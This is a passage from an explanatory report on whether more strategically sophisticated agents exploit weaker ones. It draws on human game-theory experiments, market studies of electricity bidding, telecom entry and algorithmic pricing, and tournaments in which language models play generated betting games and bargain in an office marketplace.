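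The roles also mattered a great deal when people played each other. In another experiment, with 64 students in Lyon, only 15% of those in the hard role earned more than their opponents. Those who learned in a more sophisticated way narrowed the gap, but mainly by reducing their opponents' earnings, as their own hardly rose.

In simulations, Griessinger and colleagues gave both sides the same learning algorithm, and the agent in the easy role still earned more. A payoff gap between agents in different roles, such as a buyer and a seller, may therefore have nothing to do with their relative sophistication. Testing whether it does would require swapping the roles, or at least comparing each agent with others in the same role.

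### Does the same person stay ahead?

Stronger players can systematically exploit weaker ones only if whatever makes them stronger carries over from one game to the next. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether depth of reasoning carries over. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games from two families and didn't tell them any results until the end.

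Four of the ten games were undercutting games. In one of these, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A 4 beats anything higher, 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2. The winner takes $10 from the loser. A level-1 player picks 4, which does best against a random choice. A level-2 player picks 3 to beat 4, and a level-3 player picks 2 to beat 3. The other six were two-person guessing games, in which each player tries to match some multiple of the other's number.

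| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Deeper player stayed deeper | Deeper player became shallower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% | 45% | 13% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| One family and the other | 27% | 29% | 23% | 25% |

The last two columns compare pairs of students. In the undercutting games, the student who reasoned more deeply in one game usually reasoned at least as deeply as the other student in another game. In the guessing games, the order was almost as likely to reverse as to stay the same. A student's depth in one family of games did not predict their depth in the other.

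Some of this instability may be measurement noise. Only 14% of the guesses exactly matched what any level would choose, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, where people had longer instructions and had to pass a test on best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb people have for playing games, and that only some situations prompt it.

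The students also took five short tests, including an IQ test, a memory test and one that asked them to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores mostly failed to predict their levels. The higher scorers in Gill and Prowse's experiment had no advantage in the first round either. Ability began to matter there when people could learn from results, which the Ohio State students couldn't do.

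Good reasoning in a first encounter also doesn't seem to predict good learning later. In *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* (Iriberri and Garcia-Pola, 2019), 198 students played 14 games, each with three options per player, and then played them all again. The second time, the students saw what they and their new opponent had chosen in the first part.

About 57% of the students were best described as repeating their earlier choices, whatever the opponent had done. Another 28% best-responded to the opponent's earlier choice, and the rest seemed to expect the opponent to adjust as well. Students who had started at level 2 were no more likely to respond to the new information than those who had started with simpler rules. Of the level-2 group, 63% repeated their earlier choices, compared with 53% of the others, but the difference is too small to mean much.

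One replay is a very short test of learning, but Griessinger and colleagues found a similar result over 100 rounds. Their students also played some one-shot games, and their depth of reasoning in those games didn't correspond to how sophisticated their learning was in the repeated game.

Gill and Prowse found that more able people had an advantage on average across hundreds of students, but this was in one game, with the same opponents and regular feedback, so the advantage was systematic only in a limited sense. The deeper reasoner in one game may not be the deeper reasoner in the next, and the evidence from Ohio State suggests that a ranking of players by level would be a poor guide to who could exploit whom in an unfamiliar game. A claim that one AI agent systematically exploits another would need evidence from several kinds of game.

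### Depth that depends on stakes and opponents

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), people behave as if they decide how far to reason by weighing the value of each further step against the mental effort it takes. Suppose a player values the effort of a third step at $2. They stop at two steps if they expect the third to gain them $1, but continue if they expect it to gain them $5. For an AI agent, the counterpart of mental effort would be computing time.

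A player's choice also depends on how far they think the opponent has reasoned. Alaoui and Penta use a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who ask for the same amount each get 10 extra. A player who has worked out four steps could ask for 16. If they think the opponent will stop at one step and ask for 19, they should ask for 18 instead. A player who can manage only one step asks for 19 even against an opponent they know is more sophisticated, because they can't work out what that opponent will do.

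This lets the more able player target a weaker opponent by reducing their reasoning to one step above the opponent's, while the weaker opponent can't add steps to match them. The model also allows a player to know they are facing a stronger opponent, which the basic level-k model rules out.

To test the model, Alaoui and Penta divided students by degree subject or test score, and told them which group their opponent came from. They also varied the reward for reasoning correctly. The students reasoned through more steps when the stakes were higher and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's group made more difference when the stakes were low.

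In another treatment, students played against choices that members of the other group had made when playing each other, so they did not need to consider what those opponents thought of them. The results also fitted the model, which suggests that people consider both how capable their opponents are and what those opponents believe about them.

A player with this flexibility still has to judge the opponent correctly, and one who underestimates an opponent will stop reasoning too soon. Gill and Prowse's higher scorers seem to have made a similar mistake when they reasoned less against weaker groups, because more steps would have earned them more even there. In the Ohio State experiment, students played each game against the highest scorers on the tests, the lowest scorers, and a random opponent. Some changed their choices for a stronger opponent, but neither their test scores nor their levels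 predicted which students would. It isn't clear, then, that the people best able to exploit others are also the ones who adjust to them.

Raising the stakes could help or hurt a weaker player. A weaker player who had stopped early only because further thought didn't seem worthwhile may now reason far enough to protect themselves. If they had already reached their limit, only the stronger player can reason further, though reasoning beyond two steps gains nothing against an opponent stuck at one.

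Experience can raise the limit on people's strategic sophistication. *Plasticity of strategic sophistication in interactive decision-making* (Di Guida, Marchiori and Polonio, 2021), an eye-tracking study of games with three options per player, found that full feedback from earlier games could make people significantly more sophisticated. How much they learned depended heavily on which games they had played, even when the games should in principle have been equally instructive. Rampal's newcomers learned quickly enough that gambling against them was unprofitable after two rounds, but the lower scorers in the mixed guessing groups were still falling further behind in the tenth round.

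## Laboratory experiments with people in repeated cooperation games

In the guessing game, more able players could gain only at someone else's expense. In most trade and joint work, both sides can gain, and laboratory experiments usually model this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When experimenters mixed people of different ability in that game, the less able players did better and the more able ones did worse, which is close to the opposite of what the exploitation argument predicts.

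### Mixing players of different IQ

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave 214 people in Heidelberg a Raven test and had them return on a later day to play repeated games. About half played in sessions separated by score, with IQs of roughly 102 to 127 in the higher-scoring sessions and 76 to 106 in the lower-scoring ones. The rest played in mixed sessions. The researchers didn't tell participants how they had formed the groups, and only one participant guessed that intelligence might have been a factor.

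Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units, and mutual defection paid each 25. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50, and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a supergame lasted four rounds on average. Players then moved to a new partner and played up to 42 supergames in all.

These payoffs strongly favour cooperation. If your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect for good, defecting now gains you 2 units but loses you 23 in every later round. On average, three more rounds follow.

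Over the first 20 supergames, players in high-IQ sessions earned about 2.5 units a round more than players in mixed sessions and cooperated about 10 percentage points more often. Players in low-IQ sessions earned about 5.6 units a round less than those in mixed sessions and cooperated about 22 percentage points less often. In the later supergames, low-IQ sessions were still 5.7 units behind, but the high-IQ sessions' lead had shrunk to 1.7 units, which could be due to chance. Because the high-IQ and low-IQ groups were the same size, the early figures imply that the average player earned about 1.5 units a round more in a mixed session than in a separate one.

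IQ didn't predict who would cooperate in the first round. As in Gill and Prowse's guessing game, ability started to matter only once people had some experience. Who else was in the session also mattered. Among players in the middle third of the IQ range, who are easier to compare across sessions, cooperation differed by about 30 points between low-IQ and mixed sessions, a larger difference than among all players.

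### Who earned more inside the mixed groups

The figure of 5.6 units compares players in the low-IQ sessions with all players in the mixed sessions, including the high-IQ ones. If the high-IQ players took most of the money in the mixed sessions, the low-IQ players might have gained little from mixing. The high-IQ players would have had to earn about 11 units a round more than the low-IQ players to wipe out that gain.

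Proto and colleagues don't report the two halves' earnings separately, but their estimates of how people played make a large gap unlikely. They split each person's choices into blocks of five supergames, found the simple strategy that best fit each block, and counted departures from it as errors.

| Players | Sessions | Always defecting fits best | Errors in action | Errors in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
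| High-IQ | Separate | 6% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| High-IQ | Mixed | 8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Low-IQ | Mixed | 13% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Low-IQ | Separate | 29% | 7.1% | 2.7% |

An error in action is a slip, such as pressing the wrong button. An error in transition is losing one's place in a plan, such as forgetting to stop punishing. Within the mixed sessions, neither error rate differed significantly between the low-IQ and high-IQ players. The low-IQ players were slightly more likely to defect throughout. Against a partner who retaliates, defecting throughout earns about 31 units a round, compared with 48 for mutual cooperation. If one group did this five percentage points more often than the other, their average earnings would differ by less than 1 unit a round.

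So high-IQ players probably did earn a little more than their low-IQ partners. But on this estimate, at least in the first 20 supergames, the low-IQ players were still about 5 units a round better off than among other low-IQ players, while the high-IQ players were about 2 units a round worse off than among other high-IQ players.

### How mistakes make people harsher

A single accidental defection in this game can disrupt cooperation for many rounds. If both players are using tit-for-tat, the second player retaliates against the first, who retaliates in turn, and they can go on trading defections. If both are using grim trigger, the mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the supergame. Cooperation is therefore less valuable among people who often make such mistakes, and players have more reason to defect from the start.

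Proto and colleagues worked this out in a model of a population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy is doing best. In the case where people either always defect or play tit-for-tat, with the payoffs from the experiment, and nobody makes mistakes, defection takes over only when more than 84% start out defecting. The threshold falls to about 68% if tit-for-tat players lose track of where they are in the strategy 10% of the time, and to about 49% if they do so 20% of the time. The error rates in the table are well below that, but people made more mistakes early on, when they were settling on a strategy.

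After a partner defected, high-IQ players in mixed sessions were less likely to cooperate in the next round than high-IQ players in separate sessions. Low-IQ players showed no such difference.

The high-IQ players weren't using this harshness to exploit particular weak partners. They didn't know anyone's score and changed partners every few rounds, so they could adapt only to the general standard of play. Punishing a defector also takes nothing from an innocent partner. The harshness may even have helped the low-IQ players, who made fewer slips in mixed sessions than in sessions of their own. Proto and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment may have kept them more focused.

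Proto and colleagues fitted a learning model to players' opening moves and found that players with higher IQs revised their beliefs about others more quickly, but were no better at choosing the best response to those beliefs. Low-IQ players revised their beliefs faster in mixed sessions than in separate ones, possibly because partners who play consistently are easier to learn from.

### Telling players who scored higher

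The participants in the earlier Heidelberg experiment couldn't have singled out weak partners. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 430 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt the information to do so. While they played, these people saw a line on the screen marking their own Raven score and a narrow band containing their partner's. The others played the same games without this information.

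In the prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as before, the information made the higher scorer in a pair about 12 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation. The effect was stronger when the scores were further apart. Compared with when scores were hidden, lower scorers earned about 2.3 units less in the opening round of a supergame, while higher scorers earned no more. Lambrecht and colleagues think higher scorers didn't trust a lower-scoring partner to understand the long-term value of cooperating.

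In the mailing-list discussion described earlier, Wei Dai suggested that people might refuse to cooperate with someone they knew to be smart. In this experiment, it was mainly the smarter player who withheld cooperation. Lower scorers opened with cooperation a little less often when they could see the scores, though this result is statistically weak. But in the second half of the session, the estimated share of them who cooperated unconditionally with a higher scorer rose from 2% to 24%.

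Other participants played the battle of the sexes, the game in which two colleagues want to meet but prefer different offices. In one version, a player earned 48 for meeting at their preferred place, 25 for meeting at the other player's, and nothing if they failed to meet. The fair solution is to take turns, which gives each player an average of 36.5 a round.

When the scores were visible in this version, higher scorers insisted on their own preference more often. The same people did so more against lower scorers than against higher ones, which is good evidence of targeting. But higher scorers got their preferred outcome no more often than when the scores were hidden, because the pairs more often failed to meet. Lower scorers earned about 2.5 units less a round than when the scores were hidden. This looks like an attempt at exploitation that hurt the weaker player without benefiting the stronger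 one. The experiment doesn't show whether lower scorers would have done better with each other, because the comparison is with pairs who couldn't see each other's scores.

In a second version, giving way paid only 12. Higher scorers no longer pushed for their own preferred outcome when they could see the scores, and lower scorers got theirs about 5 percentage points more often, which raised their earnings by nearly 2 units a round. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that people are less willing to concede when it pays so little, and that the higher scorers anticipated this. If so, the higher scorers were in the same position as the level-2 player in Hawk-Dove, who does best by giving way.

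In both versions, the differences in strategy had mostly faded by the second half of the session. Knowing a partner's test score seems to matter most when people have little experience with the game.

### Levels of reasoning about whole strategies

None of these experiments measured depth of reasoning. It is hard to measure in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best response in a single round whatever a player expects the other to do, so every player from level 1 up should defect. The level-k model, applied one round at a time, can't distinguish between these levels or explain why players at any of them cooperate.

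Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, avoid this problem by applying the model to plans for a whole supergame. Their data come from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 supergames. The chance of another round was again 75%, but mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. At the start of each supergame, each student picked one of ten strategies for the computer to play. These included always defecting, always cooperating, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and more lenient or more suspicious variants. In the first and last supergames, the students also estimated how many of the others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

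A level-0 player picks one of the ten strategies at random. A level-1 player expects all ten to be equally common and chooses the best response to that mixture. A level-2 player expects others to choose as level-1 players do and chooses the best response to that. The students' estimates are essential for telling the levels apart, because two people can choose the same strategy for different reasons. Someone who always defects might expect a random mixture of strategies (level 1) or expect everyone else to defect (level 2).

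Few people fit either description exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed some error in both choices and beliefs. They chose the tolerance that let the most students fit exactly one of the two levels. It accepted choices and beliefs that earned up to about 11 or 12% less than the ideal ones.

| Consistent with | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
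| Both levels | 35% | 26% |
| Neither level | 31% | 34% |

The method therefore assigns a single level to only 35% of the students at the start and 40% at the end. About a third don't fit the model at all, even with a tolerance chosen to classify as many people as possible. Still, the shift from level 1 to level 2 with experience is statistically clear, and it also appears with other tolerances.

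Students who did better on a test of visual patterns tended to reason at a higher level. Among those with a single level, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. But test scores didn't predict how much a student cooperated.

Gill and Rosokha point out that this is consistent with the explanation based on mistakes. The computer carried out every strategy perfectly, so the less able students could not make mistakes in carrying them out. But the lack of mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because their students all played in groups of mixed ability. In the Heidelberg experiment, the two halves behaved fairly similarly once they were mixed, even though people could make mistakes.

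A higher level also doesn't make a player consistently more or less cooperative. When mutual cooperation paid only 32, always defecting was the best response to a random mixture, and level-2 students, who mostly expected defection, chose it 84% of the time in the first supergame. When mutual cooperation paid 48, none of the level-2 students chose a strategy that opened with defection, and 36% chose to cooperate unconditionally. (These figures include students who fitted both levels, whom Gill and Rosokha assigned to the level closer to their beliefs.)

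Strictly applied, the model does predict a little exploitation when cooperation pays 48. The best response to a random mixture is then a lenient form of grim trigger, which overlooks a single defection. A level-2 player who was certain of facing that strategy should defect in the first round and then cooperate. The player would earn 50 units instead of 48 in that round and the partner would earn 36 units less, which would meet all three tests for exploitation.

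The level-2 students didn't try it, apparently because they thought more than a third of the others would choose tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a similar strategy that punishes the first defection immediately. Against such a mixture, the likely punishment outweighs the gain of 2 units. Taking advantage of a partner makes sense for a deeper reasoner only if they are fairly sure the partner will forgive.

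### Why contests and cooperation give different results

A weak player's mistakes help the opponent in a contest but hurt the partner in a cooperative game. In the guessing game, a poor guess makes it easier for someone else to win the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma, an accidental defection immediately costs the partner 36 units, and both players lose more if it sets off retaliation. An able player therefore has good reason to want a partner who makes few mistakes.

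Mixing also had opposite effects on how people learned. In Gill and Prowse's mixed groups, lower scorers were less likely to move up a level than in groups of only lower scorers. In the mixed prisoner's dilemma sessions, low-IQ players learned to cooperate sooner. One likely reason is that a partner who reliably rewards cooperation and punishes defection makes the benefit of cooperating easy to see, and gains when the other player learns to cooperate, whereas a rival in a contest gains nothing by helping an opponent improve.

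The battle of the sexes has elements of both, like haggling over a price. The players' interests conflicted over where to meet, and on that question higher scorers tried to take advantage of lower scorers.

The encouraging result in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on how little players could gain by exploiting a partner. Even against the easiest victim, a partner who always cooperates, defecting in every round would have earned 50 units a round, only 2 more than cooperating. If a lone defector got 80 instead, mutual cooperation would still produce the highest total and could still be an equilibrium, but exploiting that partner would earn an extra 32 units a round. The Heidelberg experiment gives little indication of whether able players would pass up a gain of that size.

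## Evidence from real markets

Firms that compete in the same market for years have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and more time to learn about each other. But economists have to infer a firm's sophistication from its decisions or from the people who run it. The firms that seem to reason best are often also the biggest or the fastest, so it is hard to tell whether their advantage comes from reasoning, size or speed.

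### Bidding for electricity in Texas

*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to power companies in Texas. The companies sold most of their electricity in advance. An hourly auction, which handled 2 to 5% of trade, then adjusted production to match actual demand. Each company stated how much it would produce at each price, and all of them received the same market price. The study covers 12 companies, with about two-thirds of the state's generating capacity, in 99 early-evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003.

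An economist who sees only prices can't usually tell whether a firm has high costs or is bidding badly. Here, Hortaçsu and colleagues knew each company's costs, so they could work out its most profitable bid against the bids its rivals actually made. Only the largest company earned more than half of the extra profit available from bidding well. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts to spare but offered only 35, at high prices.

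In Hortaçsu and colleagues' model, a level-0 company uses the auction only to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company thinks all its rivals do this, so it expects little competition and asks for high prices. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices. The researchers let a company's likely level depend on its size and fitted this relationship to the real bids. They estimated that the smallest company had about a 50% chance of being level 0 and a 35% chance of being level 1, while the largest company bid almost as equilibrium theory predicts.

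A two-month outage at a nuclear plant provided a separate test of whether the companies thought about their rivals. The outage left less spare capacity elsewhere, so each company could profit by asking for more money for extra output. The three largest companies changed their bids accordingly, but the three smallest did not, even though they responded to changes in their own costs.

The large companies were therefore paying attention to the competition, but the small ones could have done better without working out what their rivals were thinking. The grid operator published the companies' combined bids two days after each auction. Every company except the largest would have earned more by calculating and submitting its best response to the bids from three days earlier.

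Larger companies also put more effort into the auction. Hortaçsu and colleagues visited some of the companies and found that the large ones had trading floors, staff with PhDs and specially written software. Staff at the small ones tended to know more about running the plant than about trading, and had little time to spend on the auction. Slides on the study compare a trader at a company with two generating units, who had spent most of their career in system operations, with one at a company with 13 units, who had come from energy trading. When the model accounted for whether the trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance, the estimated effect of size fell by almost four-fifths. This result is suggestive at best, because it is based on only 12 companies and on staff backgrounds pieced together partly from LinkedIn.

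The gap in performance is clear, but the estimated levels are not independent evidence of its cause, because Hortaçsu and colleagues inferred them from the bids, and in this market the bids that count as more sophisticated are also more profitable. The levels also depend on what the model assumes about level 0. Pakes (2017), discussing a draft of *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, pointed out that the work needed detailed assumptions that nobody had tested before, though he thought research on the question had to start somewhere.

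### Who paid for the small companies' mistakes

When a small company bids too high to sell power from its cheap plants, a more expensive plant has to run instead. In hours when the grid needs extra power, this tends to raise the price, so the company's rivals probably gain. Their gain doesn't mean they are harming the company in the sense of the second test, because a company that has no contracts left to cover and offers nothing for sale earns nothing in the auction, whether or not its rivals are sophisticated.

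Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the six smallest companies became as sophisticated as the median-sized one. Production costs fell by about 7% in auctions for extra power and 18% in auctions to cut output. In the auctions for extra power, costs would still have fallen by about 6% if rivals hadn't noticed the change. Rivals that did notice also offered more power, because bids are strategic complements. Making the larger companies as sophisticated as the largest one reduced costs by only about 3% in auctions for extra power.

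A small company could also hand over its bidding to a more sophisticated one, through a merger or a contract. In auctions for extra power, the market became more efficient when the largest company took over bidding for the smallest, with production costs falling by 2.6%. Production costs rose by 10% when it took over bidding for the median-sized company, because the combined company controlled more of the supply and had more power to push up the price.

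The small companies were slow to correct their mistakes. They had bid in hourly auctions for a full year before the study period began, and Hortaçsu and colleagues found almost no further learning over the next six months. But in an earlier paper on the same market, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortaçsu and Puller found that smaller firms did move closer to the theoretical benchmark over time. Either way, they learned far more slowly than the newcomers in Rampal's experiment, who improved within a few rounds. The mistakes may have lasted so long because a company that stays out of an auction doesn't see a loss in its accounts.

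### Entering local telephone markets

A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. New companies had to choose which cities to enter, and many crowded into the same ones. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, used a cognitive hierarchy model to study how well the companies' managers had anticipated this crowding.

The data cover 96 companies and 234 mid-sized cities in 1998. A level-0 company enters any city that would be profitable if it had no competitors. A level-1 company expects all the others to do that, so it stays out of many cities. Companies at higher levels forecast their competitors' choices more accurately. Goldfarb and Xiao estimated how the average level varied with the characteristics of the company and its chief executive. It was higher for executives with more experience and for those with a degree in economics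 or business, and these executives tended to enter cities with fewer competitors. The degree made more difference among executives with little experience.

Companies with higher estimated sophistication were more likely to survive until 2002, and the survivors among them had higher revenues. Goldfarb and Xiao had no data on profits, so this is only indirect evidence of a payoff gap. Among companies that had entered comparable cities with the same number of competitors, the executives' experience and education didn't predict survival, which suggests that the advantage came from choosing the right cities. But Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge that well-connected executives might simply have had inside information about their competitors' plans.

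The more sophisticated companies may have helped the less sophisticated ones by staying out of crowded markets. Suppose a city can support two new telephone companies and five have licences to operate there. If none considers the competition, all five enter and lose money. If two foresee the crowd and stay away, the other three still lose money, but less. The two that stay away avoid a loss without taking anything from the others. In the less crowded cities they did enter, the sophisticated companies may have taken customers from less sophisticated competitors. Finding out whether this left those competitors worse off would require a comparison with similar cities where all the entrants were unsophisticated, which real markets rarely provide.

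The average estimated number of steps of reasoning rose from 2.6 in 1998 to 4.35 in 2002, after many of the companies had failed. The later figure is harder to interpret because by then companies could see where others had already entered. Goldfarb and Xiao also couldn't tell how much of the rise came from companies learning and how much from the less sophisticated ones going out of business.

### When sophistication raises prices

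In both of these markets, sophisticated firms were better at anticipating what their competitors would do. A manager who also anticipates how competitors will react to a price cut may decide not to make one. Gill and Rosokha describe a study of petrol stations, *Minds, models and markets* (Han, Huffman and Liu, 2026), in which managers with higher cognitive skill set higher prices. Han and colleagues measured the managers' levels separately, with a variant of the 11–20 game, and also asked them survey questions. They interpret the results to mean that level-2 managers foresee that rivals will respond to a price cut and level-1 managers don't.

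For example, suppose two neighbouring stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, earning $500 each. If one of them cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 8,000 litres and earns $640, while the other sells 2,000 and earns $200. But if the other station matches the cut the next day, both go back to selling 5,000 litres and earn $400 each. A level-1 manager cuts the price because he expects to earn $640, while a level-2 manager leaves it alone because he expects the other station to match the cut.

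Two level-2 managers would each earn $100 a day more than two level-1 managers, and drivers would pay the extra $200. A level-1 manager with a level-2 neighbour earns $640 on the day of the cut, because the neighbour didn't cut first. So the less sophisticated manager can do better here, at least briefly. The three tests for exploitation compare only the competitors with each other, so they wouldn't measure the cost to drivers.

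When two sides negotiate a price directly, a better deal for one is more likely to come at the other's expense. In *Driving a Bargain*, Hankins, Liu and Sosyura measured hospital managers' negotiating skill by the prices they had paid for vehicles. Hospitals got better prices from insurers when their managers were more skilled, even for identical procedures at the same hospital. They also looked at cases where managers had left because of natural causes, which makes it more likely that the managers' skill was responsible for the better prices. But a good price could come from preparation or patience as easily as from predicting what the insurer would accept. Showing that the managers targeted weaker negotiators would require evidence that they bargained differently with them. The same kind of evidence would be needed for the stronger model in Anthropic's office marketplace.

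### Trading on speed

In financial markets, a trader can profit from another's mistake without reasoning about the other trader. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for £10.01, and then news raises its value to £10.03. The dealer will try to cancel the offer, but a faster trader may buy the share first and gain 2p at the dealer's expense. Traders call such an outdated offer a stale quote.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often high-frequency traders race each other on the London Stock Exchange. They used records of traders' messages to the exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, there was about one race a minute per share, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. A typical race lasted between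 5 and 10 millionths of a second.

The winner of a single race gains, on average, only about half of the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races amount to a tax on trading of roughly 0.5 basis points, or about 50p on every £10,000. They put the total at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. Dealers who expect to lose some races charge more for every trade to cover their losses, so other investors pay part of the cost.

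Each race is close to a constant-sum game, so the dealer's loss counts as harm. But the fast trader is responding to an out-of-date price, whoever posted it, and would gain just as much from a very sophisticated dealer with a slow connection. Six firms also accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses, so the fastest firms were mostly racing each other rather than preying on weaker ones.

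### Pricing algorithms that move at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large online retailers in the United States. Some could change prices within hours, while others did so only about once a week. The faster retailers charged less for the same products.

Brown and MacKay argue that a slow shop has less to gain from a low price because it knows a fast shop will quickly undercut whatever price it sets. For example, suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 100 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price and plus one for every dollar of the other's.

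| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slow shops, setting prices at the same time | $33.33 | – | $2,222 each | – |
| One slow shop and one fast shop | $35.71 | $33.93 | $2,232 | $2,302 |

The fast shop earns more than the slow one, but the slow shop also earns slightly more than it would against another slow shop. The fast shop's advantage therefore doesn't harm the slow one, but customers pay higher prices at both. The fast shop only has to respond to a price it can already see, which takes at most one step of reasoning.

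A firm that can change its prices faster than its rival may do much better if it can also commit to a pricing rule. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay model a firm whose algorithm responds to its rival's prices so that high prices are the rival's best choice. The rival raises its prices even though it cares only about short-run profit and never agrees to collude. The firm with the algorithm can earn more than its share of what the two would earn by colluding, and customers can be worse off than under collusion.

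Once the firm has set the rule, it doesn't have to reason more deeply than its rival, as with extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. The result is theoretical and would be hard to confirm from prices alone, because a shop that designed its algorithm to steer one particular rival may post the same prices as a shop that applies the same rule to everyone. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see the algorithm, or change the rival's behaviour and watch how the algorithm responds.

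## Experiments with unequal AI agents in contests and bargaining

Researchers can test AI agents in ways that real markets rarely allow. They can match the same agent against many opponents, swap roles, reveal or hide the opponent's strategy, and repeat the encounter hundreds of times.

### Betting games that no model has seen

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new two-player betting games similar to poker, because a language model may have memorised how to play the well-known ones. In one game, each player gets 10 chips and three cards from an eight-card deck, and can risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards. A pair of jacks raises a hand's score and every king lowers it.

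Twelve language models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each match was a single deal, after which the two models swapped seats and played again. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponent's identity.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, 3.3 chips a game above the lowest-rated model, Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B. Each chip that passes from one player to the other changes the difference between their results by two, so based on the ratings, Llama would lose about 1.6 chips to Astra in an average deal. But Llama was far behind all the others, and without it the gap between best and worst shrinks to about 1.3 chips a game.

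The gap grew to 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games. Some of that growth reflects higher stakes, but adjusted for stakes, the gap was still about 1.35 times as large as on all 50 games. Shadarevian and colleagues picked those eight partly because the models' results diverged on them, which could exaggerate the growth. However, the gap was nearly as wide (5.2 chips) on the eight games where the best move depends most on how the rest of the deal unfolds, which they measured without using the models' results.

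These games are constant-sum and the models took turns in each position, so any loss by a weaker model to a stronger one harms the weaker model as well as creating a payoff gap.

The advantage also carried over to other games, whereas the Ohio State students' depth of reasoning did not. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten of the models ranked in almost the same order in these games as in the betting games, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A public ranking of the models' general ability predicted the results less well.

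### How much of the gap is error

For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues worked out the equilibrium strategy and had ten of the models play against it. An equilibrium strategy is the same against every opponent, and a player can lose to it on average only by making mistakes. The five frontier models in this test broke even. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal, so a weak model can lose heavily to an opponent that isn't trying to exploit it.

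The weaker models' mistakes were mostly basic misjudgments of how strong their hands were. On the easiest third of the games, 89% of their moves were as good as any available, compared with 98% for the frontier models. On the hardest third, the figures were 69% and 93%, though the researchers could solve only two of the games in that group.

Stronger models had a smaller lead in games where the best move depends on who the opponent is, the opposite of what we would expect if they won by reading their opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues also had another model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. In games that called for planning ahead or for careful use of private information, models that did more of that kind of reasoning won more chips, but more reasoning about the opponent had no such benefit.

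In a single deal, though, a player sees only a few of its opponent's moves, so it has little to reason about. To find out what models could do with better information, the researchers had three of them write complete strategies for 20 of the games as programs, which other models then played against. The players averaged 0.72 more chips a game when they could read the program's strategy in advance than when they could not.

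In five games small enough to solve exactly, they also scored each player's response to the program from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible).

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 by chance.) Once they knew what their opponent would do, the two stronger models gained almost as much as they could, while Llama did no better than before. Over all 20 games, Llama gained 0.45 chips from disclosure and the other two nearly 0.9 each, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that stronger models benefit more.

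The stronger models can target an opponent when given its whole strategy. Much of their lead in the tournament came from making fewer mistakes, without that information. An agent that meets the same partner every day would have to work out the partner's strategy from its moves, which this experiment doesn't test.

Opponents could also exploit the models' predictability, because the models rarely randomised as equilibrium play requires. The strongest models almost always made the same choice in the same position. But Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who knew a model's habits could have gained only about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest, assuming the model otherwise played the equilibrium strategy.

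Extra thinking time seems to help a little. Each of four models won more chips against the same opponents with a high limit on thinking time than with a low one. The gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.53 chips a game, but only the largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant.

### Who did better in the office marketplace

In trade, a weaker agent's result depends on both the number of deals it makes and the price. Anthropic ran Project Deal, the office market described at the start, in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. In the run that led to real exchanges of goods, the agents for the 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

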